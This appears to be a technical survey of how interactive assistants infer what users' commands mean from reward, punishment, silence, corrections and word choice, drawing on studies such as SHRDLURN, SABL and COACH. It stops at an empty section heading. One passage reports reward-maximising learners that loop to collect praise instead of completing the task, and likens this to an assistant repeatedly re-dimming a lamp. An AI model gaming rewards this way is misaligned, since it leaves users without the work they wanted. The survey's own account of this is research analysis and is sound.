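# How interactive assistants learn what a user's commands mean from reward and correction

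## What the assistant must learn and what it learns from

Interactive assistants, from household robots to chat programs, act on short requests, or commands, from people. A command such as "bring me the red bag" leaves most of the task unstated. The task the user has in mind is the command's intended meaning. An assistant that starts without the user's vocabulary has to learn it from how the user responds to what it does.

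Turing (1950) proposed a "child machine" that a teacher trains with rewards and punishments. Whatever happened shortly before a punishment becomes less likely to recur, and whatever led up to a reward becomes more likely. If the teacher has no other means of communication, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child learning a poem this way would have to guess the text and receive a blow for every wrong guess. Turing therefore proposed a separate channel for giving orders in some language, with rewards and punishments used to teach the machine to obey them. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) surveys later work, starting with John McCarthy's 1959 proposal for an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told.

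### One command, two meanings

Take a user who says "dim" to an assistant that controls the lamps in a study. There is a desk lamp, and a floor lamp beside the sofa. The assistant has two candidate meanings for the command: "lower the desk lamp" and "lower the lamp nearest me". The user means the lamp nearest me, but has so far only ever said "dim" while sitting at the desk. The exchange runs as a loop:

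1. The user says "dim".
2. The assistant gives each candidate meaning a probability, using the word itself, the surroundings and whatever it has learned from earlier commands.
3. It picks a meaning, usually the most probable one, works out what that meaning calls for in the present situation, and does it. The desk lamp goes down.
4. The user responds with praise, a complaint or a correction, or does nothing at all.
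5. The assistant shifts its probabilities to fit the response, and the new values are its starting point the next time somebody says "dim".

*Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, 2014) describes an agent that learns commands in a simulated home. The agent starts on the task it considers most probable, and the trainer can reward it, punish it or do nothing after each step. If another task becomes more probable, the agent switches to it partway through, so feedback can correct a misunderstanding during the task. When the session ends, the system uses the final probabilities to retrain the part that links words to tasks, which makes later misunderstandings less likely.

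The problem arises between steps 3 and 4, because the user sees a lamp grow darker but not the interpretation that made it do so. Turing also expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (2016) introduced a game with the same limitation, called SHRDLURN, in which a person types an instruction such as "remove red" and the computer offers a ranked list of block arrangements that might result. The person picks the arrangement they wanted but never sees the logical operations that produced it, so the pick supports every interpretation that leads to that arrangement. Likewise, praise for lowering the desk lamp supports both candidate meanings as long as the user stays at the desk. Here "lower the desk lamp" is a spurious meaning, a wrong one that happens to produce the result the user wanted.

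### What a meaning looks like inside a learner

Grounding means linking a word to the objects, properties or actions it refers to. An assistant must store these links in some format, and the format determines whether it can still interpret the word correctly after the furniture in a room is moved.

One format for a learned task is a goal, a description of the states of the world that count as success, such as "the desk lamp is darker than before". The assistant then plans how to reach one of those states. Laird, Mohan and colleagues, in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, compare this with storing a procedure, which is a list of steps. Procedures suit tasks such as baking, where few people could work out the steps from a description of the cake. But an agent that stores only the steps has no record of what each one is for, so a small change in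 the task or an interruption can make it fail. Some tasks also involve a quantity to maximize or minimize, as when a user wants the room as dark as possible with the page still readable.

A reward function is more general than a goal. It assigns a number to what happens, and the assistant looks for behaviour that scores well. The function is the assistant's model of what the user wants, whereas a reward is a signal the user sends. In the simulated home of MacGlashan and colleagues, the task of taking an object to a room is a function worth 1 if the object ends up in the room and 0 otherwise. It has blanks for the object and the room, which the words of the command help to fill. "Dim" has one blank, for the lamp. One of the rival meanings fills it with a fixed object, and the other with a description that picks out a new object whenever the user walks across the room. *Grounding English Commands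 to Reward Functions*, by MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, contrasts this approach with earlier systems that translated a command straight into a sequence of actions.

The meaning can also be a small program. Semantic parsers translate sentences into formal expressions that a computer can run. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (2016) gives the example max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), the largest prime below ten. Annotating sentences with such expressions is laborious, so researchers often train a parser on questions and answers alone. The parser must then infer the program from the question and its answer, 7. As in the lamp example, this is ambiguous, because many other programs also return 7, such as the largest prime below eight or three plus four.

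### What each kind of feedback can tell the learner

Najar and Chetouani separate evaluative feedback, which grades an action, from corrective feedback, which implies that the action was wrong and indicates the right one. Reward and punishment are evaluative. A plain yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit of information, the same limit Turing described. One bit is enough to decide between two meanings if it arrives in the right situation. Telling apart a thousand equally likely meanings can take ten such signals, even if every action splits the remaining candidates in half.

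People do not hand out rewards on a fixed scale, either. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed reading all feedback as a choice from a set of options, some of them unspoken. If the user's wishes correspond to a reward function r, the probability that the user picks option c is

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where ψ(c) is the behaviour that the option stands for and β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random and the learner gets nothing from it. For punishment, Jeon and colleagues take the comparison to be between what the assistant did and what the user expected, because experiments had found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. A user who expected half brightness may scold an assistant that lowered the correct lamp by a tenth. If the learner takes this as a verdict on the choice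 of lamp, it moves away from the right meaning.

Silence is harder to interpret. Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues say in *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning* that a learner must treat inaction as an intentional act. Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* that a trainer may withhold reward to signal a failure, or withhold punishment to signal that all is well. In a home, the user may also have left the room. A learner can use silence as evidence only if it has some idea of the trainer's habits, and MacGlashan and colleagues advise ignoring silence otherwise.

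A choice from a list can carry more information than a yes or no, up to three bits if the list has eight entries. A correction can carry even more, depending on its wording. Suppose the user, now on the sofa, watches the desk lamp dim and says "no, the floor lamp". That rules out "lower the desk lamp" as the meaning of the command, but fits both "lower the floor lamp" and "lower the lamp nearest me". "No, the one nearest me" would state the rule directly. Formal models of reward learning often miss this difference. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which models ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions in the framework of Jeon and colleagues, treats a correction as a change to the behaviour the assistant produced. A spoken correction can address either the behaviour or the meaning of the command, and the learner has to work out which.

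The messiest source is the user's next message. "Thanks, now put the radio on" contains both a reward and a new command, and a repeated "dim" in a louder voice is probably a punishment. Language-model assistants routinely receive such messages. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (2019) identifies the central difficulty, which is that the learner must parse feedback correctly before it can learn from it, so it has to learn to interpret feedback while also learning from it.

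*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) works out how much these differences matter in a stylised problem, where a learner must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps with S options at each step. It measures difficulty as the length of the longest series of attempts in which, at every attempt, two hypotheses can fit all the earlier feedback but still give that attempt different values. The right-hand column below applies the paper's formulas to a five-step evening routine with ten options per step, ignoring constant factors.

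| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows as | Ten options, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 50 |
| What the first mistake should have been | L | 5 |
| The full correct sequence | constant | 1 |

The most striking difference is between the first and second rows. Showing the learner where the mistake is, even without fixing it, removes the exponential growth because the learner can then solve the routine one step at a time.

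These guarantees rest on assumptions that can easily fail in a household. The true hypothesis must be among the candidates, the learner must be able to interpret the feedback, and the feedback must not systematically favour a wrong hypothesis. If the user means "lower whichever lamp is glaring on my screen", neither of the assistant's candidates is right, and the theory does not guarantee what it will learn. The learner in this framework also checks hypotheses much as a programmer runs tests. A hypothesis that passes has not been contradicted yet but may still be wrong, as "lower the desk lamp" may be even after a month of evenings at the desk.

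### How feedback changes the learner

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every candidate meaning. When feedback arrives, it multiplies each probability by how likely that feedback would be if the meaning were correct, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose the assistant gives "desk lamp" 0.8 and "nearest lamp" 0.2, and the user praises right actions and scolds wrong ones nine times out of ten. When the user is at the desk, the desk lamp is also the nearest, so praise for lowering it has a likelihood of 0.9 under both meanings, and no amount of that praise changes the probabilities. When the user is on the sofa, the assistant lowers the desk lamp and the user scolds it. The scolding has a likelihood of 0.1 under "desk lamp" and 0.9 under "nearest lamp", so the products are 0.08 and 0.18, which rescale to about 0.31 and 0.69.

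Other learners keep no explicit tally of hypotheses. They have a policy, the rule, often with probabilities, by which the assistant chooses actions or interpretations, and they adjust it directly. Policy gradient methods try something, look at the reward, and shift the policy's parameters w so that choices which earned a high reward become more probable. For a single choice, the classic version, called REINFORCE, comes down to

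w ← w + α · G · ∇ ln π(choice)

where π(choice) is the probability the policy gave to what it chose, G is the reward it received and α sets the size of the step. Let the policy start with the same 0.8 and 0.2, one adjustable score per meaning, a reward of 1 and a step size of 1. If it picks "desk lamp" at the desk and the user praises it, the probability of "desk lamp" rises to about 0.86, although the praise fitted both meanings equally well. Had the policy happened to pick "nearest lamp", that meaning would have gained instead. Averaged over the possible picks the changes to the scores cancel, but one household sees only one sequence of picks.

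Exploration means trying actions or interpretations that do not currently look best, in order to learn. One common method takes the best-looking option most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Another, softmax, chooses each option with a probability that rises with its score. Turing also thought it "probably wise to include a random element". But trying another interpretation helps only if it leads to a different action. At the desk, trying "nearest lamp" lowers the same lamp as before and teaches the assistant nothing about the word. HELiX, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, explores only while the remaining hypotheses imply different best actions. That is sensible for choosing actions in a situation that never changes, but in the study it would leave the meaning of "dim" undecided until the user sat somewhere else.

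### Interactive task learning

Interactive task learning is the research field that studies the whole exchange between an agent and a teacher who can talk, point and demonstrate as well as reward. Laird and colleagues use a definition by Tom Mitchell and others, in which an agent improves its performance on a task through experience, and that experience includes communicating with other agents as well as sensing and acting in the world. In practice, the agent learns new tasks and the words for them from scratch, from a few examples and while the teacher waits. Rosie, a robotic agent built by Laird's group, starts an exchange with its instructor whenever it encounters a word it does not know. A positive or negative reward is possibly the simplest thing a teacher can contribute in this setting.

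John Laird and colleagues set out the programme in a 2017 article. Its fullest early statement is *Interactive Task Learning*, a volume edited by Kevin Gluck and Laird and published by MIT Press in 2019. The book grew out of a planning meeting in April 2016 and a week-long forum in Frankfurt in May 2017, whose organisers felt that dividing the subject among separate disciplines had held it back. The chapter by Thomaz and colleagues centres on common ground, which is what teacher and learner both take to be true about the world, the task and the state of the conversation. Errors and mismatches in this common ground drive the learning.

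In the study, the user and the assistant understand "dim" differently, but nothing reveals this while the user is at the desk. How can an assistant infer what a command means from a few signals that bear only on its actions? Why might the interpretation "lower the desk lamp" persist, and even grow stronger, while the user is satisfied? What finally removes that interpretation: the user's move to the sofa, a well-worded correction, or a question from the assistant before it adjusts the lamp?

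## Reward and punishment as evidence about a command's meaning

A learner can treat a reward as something to collect or as a clue to what the user wanted. The agent that MacGlashan and colleagues trained in a simulated home in 2014 treats it as a clue. Its designer specifies the kinds of task in advance, and the experiment used two: going to a room, and taking an object to a room. The agent starts with no vocabulary, so it must learn which English words correspond to which parts of a task.

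### From a command to a task

Suppose the house has three rooms and two chairs. Any command then has nine candidate meanings, because there are three rooms to go to and six pairings of a chair with a room. A task also has several true descriptions, which may mention the colour of the room, the colour of the chair or its shape. For each task, the agent adds up how probable the user's words would be under each of those descriptions:

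P(task | command) ∝ P(task) · Σ P(description | task) · P(words | description)

The last factor comes from IBM Model 2, a word model built for machine translation. Here it treats the English command as a translation of the task description. The model starts from arbitrary values, so the agent's response to its first command is a guess.

The agent plans for every candidate task before starting on the most probable one, so it can switch partway through if feedback makes another task more probable. An action counts as correct for a task if it is one of the best available moves towards completing it. A step towards the red room may be correct for both "go to the red room" and "take the chair to the red room", in which case praise for that step supports both.

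When the trainer ends the session, the agent stores the command with every description the command might have expressed, weighted by that description's final probability. It then re-estimates the word model from all its sessions. If the agent is still unsure when a session ends, the weight is spread over several descriptions, and the agent learns less about any one of them. But the weights are the agent's own conclusions, so retraining on them can turn a wrong guess into a lasting error.

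### What a punishment or a silence is worth

To learn from a response, the agent needs the probability of that response if a given task were the intended one. Its model of the trainer has three parameters. The trainer mistakes a correct action for a wrong one, or the reverse, with probability ε. The trainer stays silent with probability μ+ after an action that seems correct and with probability μ− after one that seems wrong.

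The table applies the formulas to two trainers, both with ε = 0.1. One is silent 70% of the time whatever the agent does (μ+ = μ− = 0.7). The other is silent after 70% of the actions that seem correct to them but only 5% of those that seem wrong (μ+ = 0.7, μ− = 0.05). MacGlashan and colleagues used the second pair of values for a trainer who only punished. Each cell gives the probability of the response after a correct action, then after a wrong one.

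| Response | Correct action | Wrong action | Often silent | Punishes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1−ε)(1−μ+) | ε(1−μ+) | 0.27, 0.03 | 0.27, 0.03 |
| Punishment | ε(1−μ−) | (1−ε)(1−μ−) | 0.03, 0.27 | 0.095, 0.855 |
| Silence | (1−ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1−ε)μ− | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.635, 0.115 |

Suppose the agent gives the task it considers most likely a probability of 0.6, and its next action is correct for that task but wrong for all the others. The often-silent trainer, who punishes a correct action with probability 0.03 and a wrong one with probability 0.27, punishes the action. The weight of that task becomes 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018, and the combined weight of the others becomes 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.108. A single punishment therefore lowers the task's probability from 0.6 to about 0.14.

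If the same trainer had said nothing, the favourite would have stayed at 0.6, because silence is equally probable either way. If the trainer who punishes mistakes says nothing, the shares are 0.6 × 0.635 = 0.381 and 0.4 × 0.115 = 0.046, and the favourite rises to about 0.89. If a trainer usually rewards good actions and lets mistakes pass (μ+ = 0.05, μ− = 0.7), silence lowers the favourite to about 0.21.

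These habits affect only what silence indicates about whether an action was correct. Whatever the values of μ+ and μ−, a reward is nine times as probable after a correct action as after a wrong one, and a punishment is nine times as probable after a wrong action as after a correct one.

The agent can also become overconfident because it treats each response as independent of the others. If the trainer who punishes mistakes stayed silent for three steps, the probability of the most likely meaning would rise from 0.6 to more than 0.99. That is reasonable if the trainer was watching closely. But if the trainer had gone to answer the door or missed the mistake, the agent would become almost certain without evidence.

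### The 2014 test

The only trainer in the experiment was one of the paper's authors. The agent received seven training commands. The first four sent it to rooms of different colours, such as "go to the green room", and the last three told it to move a blue chair, a purple bag and a yellow bag, each the only movable object in its environment. The trainer rewarded and punished intermittently, and set the agent's parameters to match (ε = 0.1, both values of μ at 0.7). The agent interpreted four of the seven commands correctly without needing feedback, although MacGlashan and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

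The agent then got all five test commands right in a new environment that included a purple chair and a blue bag. One of them, "take the purple chair to the green room", was a combination it had not seen before. By then, the word model's most probable word for the property of being a bag was "bag", with probability 0.32, and its most probable word for the property of being a red room was "red", with probability 0.33. These links were still weak, but strong enough for the agent to pick the right task from a short list.

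The trainer then repeated the experiment using only punishment. The agent misinterpreted two training commands and received no explicit feedback on the other five. It still interpreted four of the five test commands correctly, and a single punishment corrected its interpretation of the fifth, "go to the blue room". The agent did this even though its parameters did not fit the trainer perfectly. With μ+ at 0.7, it predicted a reward after about a quarter of its correct actions, but this trainer gave none.

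This shows little more than that the method can work. The trainer knew how the agent interpreted feedback, chose the order of the lessons and supplied the right settings. The test commands used the same phrasing as the training commands. The first two test commands do not establish that the agent had learned the colours of objects, because an agent that had learned only the shape words could also have told the purple chair from the blue bag. The method is also hard to scale to larger houses, because it plans for every possible task and the number of tasks grows quickly with the size of the house.

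Peng and colleagues tried the approach with 30 online workers, who each trained a virtual dog on three fixed commands, twice per command. The dog learned the appropriate behaviour in 90% of the tasks, and two-thirds of the workers succeeded in all six of theirs. Accuracy was lowest, at about 82%, for "move the blue chair to the purple room". The results are evidence that ordinary people can give usable feedback, but they don't show how the agent would cope with ordinary people's language, because the workers could not choose their own words.

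### Learning the trainer's habits

An assistant in a real home would not start with the right values of μ+ and μ−. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, addresses this with strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), which uses the same model of the trainer but learns behaviour without language. Basic SABL must be given the trainer's habits beforehand, while an extended version, I-SABL, infers them.

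The inference starts from situations where rewards and punishments have already made the right action fairly clear. The learner can look back at how often the trainer was silent there after right and after wrong actions. If silence mostly followed mistakes, it should count against an action in situations that are still unclear. I-SABL alternates between estimating the habits and revising its view of the desired behaviour. In each situation it prefers the action with the highest value of

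α · (rewards − punishments) + β · silences

The weight α is larger when the trainer misjudges fewer actions. The weight β is positive if the trainer tends to be silent after correct actions and negative if the trainer tends to be silent after mistakes. With the settings for the trainer who punishes mistakes, each silence would count for nearly four-fifths as much as a reward if that trainer's habits were known.

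Loftin and colleagues tested this with people who trained an animated dog to chase rats from a cornfield. The rats came from twelve points, and the dog had four possible moves. In the first study, SABL learned the complete behaviour in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for two learners that converted feedback to numbers and averaged them. In a second study, with mostly experienced dog trainers, I-SABL learned it in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. SABL was designed for trainers who nearly always respond, but many dog trainers rewarded good moves and ignored bad ones. Many people who signed up never finished training a single dog, so the results describe the more persistent users.

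Simulations tested what happens when the assumption is badly wrong. The table gives the average number of steps the learner needed to identify one of 192 possible tasks in a grid world.

| Learner | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the habits (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |
| Knows the habits | 65 | 51 |
| Assumes frequent rewards and punishments | 153 | 191 |
| Assumes the opposite habits | Usually failed | Usually failed |

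The failures in the last row occur because a trainer who mostly rewards will usually say nothing after a mistake, and a learner built to expect punishment for mistakes treats that silence as approval. Under the simulation's settings, each such silence multiplies the odds in favour of a wrong task by about six. The simulated trainers followed exactly the kind of model the learners used, so the successes in the table are probably better than real users would produce.

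Real users are less consistent. Across the studies by Loftin and colleagues, 125 participants mainly rewarded correct actions, 93 gave both rewards and punishments freely, six mainly punished mistakes and three were mostly silent. In the command-learning study by Peng and colleagues, trainers were mostly silent after both right and wrong actions in about four-fifths of sessions, perhaps because the dog often behaved correctly without help and rewards seemed unnecessary. Of the 30 workers, 26 changed strategy at least once. Some punished mistakes until the dog succeeded, then stopped responding. An assistant therefore has to keep measuring a user's habits, because the meaning of silence may change as soon as the assistant improves.

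### When a learner collects praise

A standard reinforcement learner needs no model of the trainer. It treats rewards as amounts to add up and looks for the behaviour that earns the largest total over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. This works if the trainer has set up the rewards as incentives, but most people don't use rewards that way.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Participants saw isolated steps and responded to each on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). They tended to praise steps along the path and punish steps into the garden. With these responses, a dog that walked up the path, turned off before the house and returned to its starting point through the garden would have earned an average total of +1.20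 over the six steps. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. A dog trying to maximise praise would therefore do better to keep circling than to enter the house. Similarly, an assistant that earned praise every time it dimmed a lamp would have a reason to turn the lamp back up and dim it again.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people would change their feedback after seeing a learner collect praise instead of finishing the task. They had 180 people train dogs that learned from their feedback. Some dogs maximised reward, while others treated feedback as a signal of whether an action was correct. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as a signal reliably learned to enter the house. The reward-maximising dogs went back and forth collecting praise,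 and participants praised them no less than the others. Participants could have taught these dogs by rewarding only entry to the house and punishing wrong steps, a method that worked for simulated teachers.

This is strong evidence that people use reward to communicate, at least in a task this simple. People also seem to interpret punishment as communication. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to be as effective as a harmful one.

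The agent of MacGlashan and colleagues avoids these loops because it uses praise to infer the task instead of adding it up, and none of its candidate tasks consists of walking in circles. But it counts fewer actions as correct than many people do. In the 2015 experiment, 17 of the 39 participants praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. They seem to have meant that the path was allowed, but the agent's model would treat such praise as a mistake. An ε of 0.1 allows for occasional mistakes, but these participants gave such praise regularly.

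### Praise that depends on what the learner did before

TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, also treats feedback as a number but does not plan ahead to earn more of it. It learns to predict the reward a trainer would give for each action and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, even if another action would lead to more praise later. Its weakness is that it assumes the same action in the same situation should get the same reward each time.

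*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people judge a learner's action against what they have come to expect of that learner. Participants watched a virtual dog that was "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal in its first two attempts. On the third attempt, every dog took the same mediocre route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

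Praise for an improvement can mislead a learner that uses praise as evidence about a command. Suppose the user on the sofa says "dim" and means only the nearest lamp. Yesterday the assistant turned off every light in the study. Today it lowers both lamps, and the user says "better". The action is wrong for the intended meaning, so the Bayesian agent treats the praise as evidence against that meaning. With the numbers used earlier, and if the rival meanings called for lowering both lamps, this single "better" would reduce the probability of the intended meaning from 0.6 to 0.14.

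The 2017 paper proposed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which takes feedback as a comment on the learner's current policy. The quantity it assumes people are reporting is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is Q − V, where Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, and V is the value of following that policy from the start. Suppose turning off everything is worth 0 to the user, lowering both lamps is worth 1, and lowering only the nearest lamp is worth 2. While the assistant nearly always turns off everything, lowering both lamps has an advantage of about +1. Once it nearly always lowers only the nearest lamp, lowering both has an advantage of about −1, so the user can sensibly praise an action early in training and complain about it later. The advantage of lowering only the nearest lamp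 shrinks towards zero as the assistant adopts it, which fits the common habit of praising learners less once they are doing well.

COACH updates its policy by the REINFORCE rule, with the user's feedback in place of the total reward. If that feedback equals the advantage, the method converges to a policy that no small change would improve. The user has to estimate the current policy by watching behavior, but people may be quite good at that. When Ho and colleagues asked participants to rate a dog's ability over eight days of training, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.93 with its actual competence.

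In the 2017 study's robot trials, a co-author taught COACH five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts. Praise could also make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer first taught the robot to stay still near a ball using many rapid rewards, then later gave it only one reward for staying. Because there were fewer rewards, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

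COACH is robust, but it learns what to do without keeping a list of things the user might have meant, which is a drawback for learning commands. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, found that in a simulated grid COACH could learn from rewards for reaching the goal, for individual good actions or for improvement, while TAMER and a standard reinforcement learner handled only some of these. But a method that represented tasks as logical formulas, such as avoiding the table until the robot has been to the window, needed much less feedback than COACH on simple tasks. It also learned five compound tasks on which both COACH and TAMER failed. An explicit representation of the task therefore seems worth keeping, even if the feedback model used with it needs to change.

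### Rewards for what comes next

All these methods assume that feedback concerns something the learner has already done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had found in 2006 that this is often false. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake by using a mouse to send positive or negative messages, which they could attach to a particular object. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to use it next. Najar and Chetouani call such advice guidance because it concerns future actions. A learner that treats it as feedback on its previous action misinterprets the teacher.

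The teachers also favoured encouragement, with positive rewards making up about 70% of their feedback on average. Most showed this preference in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Some said they thought the robot would learn better that way. Others may have given up on negative messages because Sophie did not visibly react to them. Rewards became more frequent over the first three-quarters of training, as people realised their messages were having an effect. This increase contrasts with the decline found in other studies, and suggests that users adjust their feedback to how the learner seems to respond as well as to how well it performs.

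Sophie's algorithm ignored which object a message was attached to. Many participants tried at first to point out the right object, but stopped when they noticed that it made no difference.

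## Working out meaning from the user's choice of words

A user's choice of words is evidence of what a command means, because the user could have chosen other words. When the user is sitting at the desk, "dim the lamp by me" and "dim the desk lamp" ask for the same action, but someone thinking of the nearest lamp is more likely to say the first. The assistant can use this difference before it receives any feedback on its actions, whereas a reward is evidence only about what the assistant did.

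### A game that starts without a language

In SHRDLURN, the block game from *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, the computer starts with no vocabulary. The screen shows a row of stacks of coloured blocks, and only the player sees the goal arrangement. After each command, the player scrolls through the computer's ranked list of arrangements and picks one. The blocks then move to match, and the player's choice is the only feedback the computer receives.

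The candidate meanings are small programs built from a handful of parts, such as add, remove, leftmost, not and the colours. For instance, remove(leftmost(with(red))) looks at the stacks with a red block on top and takes that block off the leftmost one. The computer gives program z this probability as the meaning of command x:

p(z | x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, z))

Here φ(x, z) lists pairings between a piece of the command, up to three words long, and a piece of the program, and θ holds a weight for each pairing. The weights start at zero, so every program is equally probable at first. Once the pairing of the word "red" with the colour red gains weight, it helps with every later command that contains "red".

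Because picking arrangement y supports every program that leads to it, the computer adds up the probabilities of those programs:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all programs z that produce y

It then adjusts the weights by one gradient step to increase this sum, with a small penalty that keeps most weights at zero. Programs that were already probable get most of the credit. If the only stack with a red top is also the leftmost one, a pick after "remove red" links "red" to both the colour and the leftmost position. Only a different arrangement of blocks can separate the two meanings.

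The computer orders its list differently, scoring each arrangement by its single most probable program. The designers had tried the sum there too, but it gave too much probability to an empty board, which many programs can produce.

### Why "remove cyan" should not mean "remove red"

Early in a game, a player types "remove red" and picks the arrangement without the red blocks. The computer strengthens the links between both words and the program that removes red. The player then types "remove cyan". The computer has no data on "cyan", but "remove" is still linked to the program that removes red, so it gives removing red a probability of 0.6 and removing cyan only 0.2.

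A child would probably not make this mistake. Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel found in 1988 that children tend to reject a second name for an object they can already name, and take the new word as the name of something new. This tendency is called mutual exclusivity.

SHRDLURN reproduces it with pragmatic reasoning, which means inferring meaning by asking why a cooperative speaker chose these words and not others. The computer first imagines a speaker who has a program in mind and prefers words that the literal learner would understand. It then works backwards from the words to the program:

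S(x | z) ∝ (p(z | x) · p(x))^β

L(z | x) ∝ S(x | z) · p(z)

S is the imagined speaker and L is the pragmatic listener. p(x) and p(z) stand for how common each command and each program is, and β sets how strongly the speaker favours the clearest command. The paper's example assumes all commands and programs are equally common and sets β to 1.

| Program | Command | Literal learner | Imagined speaker | Pragmatic listener |
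|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes red | "remove red" | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Removes red | "remove cyan" | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Removes cyan | "remove red" | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Removes cyan | "remove cyan" | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Does something else | "remove red" | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Does something else | "remove cyan" | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The speaker's probabilities come from rescaling the literal learner's so that the probabilities of the two commands sum to 1 for each program. Someone who wants the red blocks gone would say "remove cyan" with probability 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.43, since the literal learner is more likely to remove red if told "remove red". Someone who wants the cyan blocks gone would say "remove cyan" with probability 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.67. The listener's probabilities come from rescaling the speaker's so that the probabilities of the three programs sum to 1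 for each command. For "remove cyan", the probability of removing red falls from 0.6 to 0.24, and the probability of removing cyan rises from 0.2 to 0.38.

This ranks the wrong program lower but doesn't identify the right one, because the other programs also reach 0.38. The computer still needs the player's pick to learn what "cyan" means. With β at 3, the value used in the experiments, the same calculation gives 0.14 for removing red and 0.43 for removing cyan.

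SHRDLURN considers only the commands it has seen so far, whereas an exact calculation would have to cover everything the player might have typed. It keeps a running total of the probability it assigned to each program across those commands, and lowers the scores of programs with high totals. This changes only the order of the list, and the system still updates its weights from the player's picks as before.

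### Consistent and inconsistent players

One hundred online workers each completed the game's 50 tasks, typing 10,223 commands in total. The table gives online accuracy, which is how often the computer's first choice matched the arrangement the player then picked. The best players are those who had to scroll least.

| Learner | Ten best players | All 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises whole commands | 25.4% | 17.6% |
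| Links parts of commands to parts of programs | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| The same, with pragmatic reasoning | 52.8% | 33.8% |

Breaking commands into parts matters far more than pragmatic reasoning, which adds 4.2 points for the best players and half a point overall. The overall figures include 22 people who never taught the computer a language and who instead typed things like "how are you" and scrolled until they found the right arrangement.

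For the less successful players, pragmatic reasoning did not help and sometimes hurt. With it, the computer treats a new word as a sign of a new meaning. If a player has been saying "remove" and switches to "discard" for the same action, the computer becomes less likely to choose the right program because it already links that program to "remove". More data would eventually correct this, but players typed most of their commands only once.

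Many players made themselves easier to learn from. "Remove the red ones" became "Remove red", and one player who put "the" in each of the first 20 commands never used it in the last 75. Others settled on one word instead of two. Five invented languages that were more precise than ordinary English. Seven of the top ten used numbers, which the computer could not represent, and one of them did well even though the computer took "pos" to mean "rightmost". Players who described the result they wanted, as in "red orange red", did badly. Some of the progress in these games therefore came from people learning what the computer could handle.

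Current language models start with a large vocabulary, but they too have to judge how far to trust a speaker's wording. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to build block structures for two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. Pia's missing details always matched the structure built just before, while Lisa's failed to match in 8 of the 12. Without any examples, the models filled in Pia's missing details correctly 89% to 98% of the time.

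In a second version of the test, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. The best approach is to guess what Pia means but ask Lisa, because following the usual inference on Lisa's incomplete instructions loses 3.3 points on average, while asking first earns 5. None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions of either speaker, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each about 12, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked Pia 8.5 on average and Lisa 9.5. Yet when asked for confidence ratings in the first version, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated their answers to Lisa's incomplete instructions clearly lower than their answers to Pia's.

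*PragReST* (2026) trains language models on pragmatic problems that the models generate themselves. Such training may improve the inferences, but the models in the block task already inferred well. They lacked a way to adjust to the person giving the instructions.

### Defining new commands in terms of old ones

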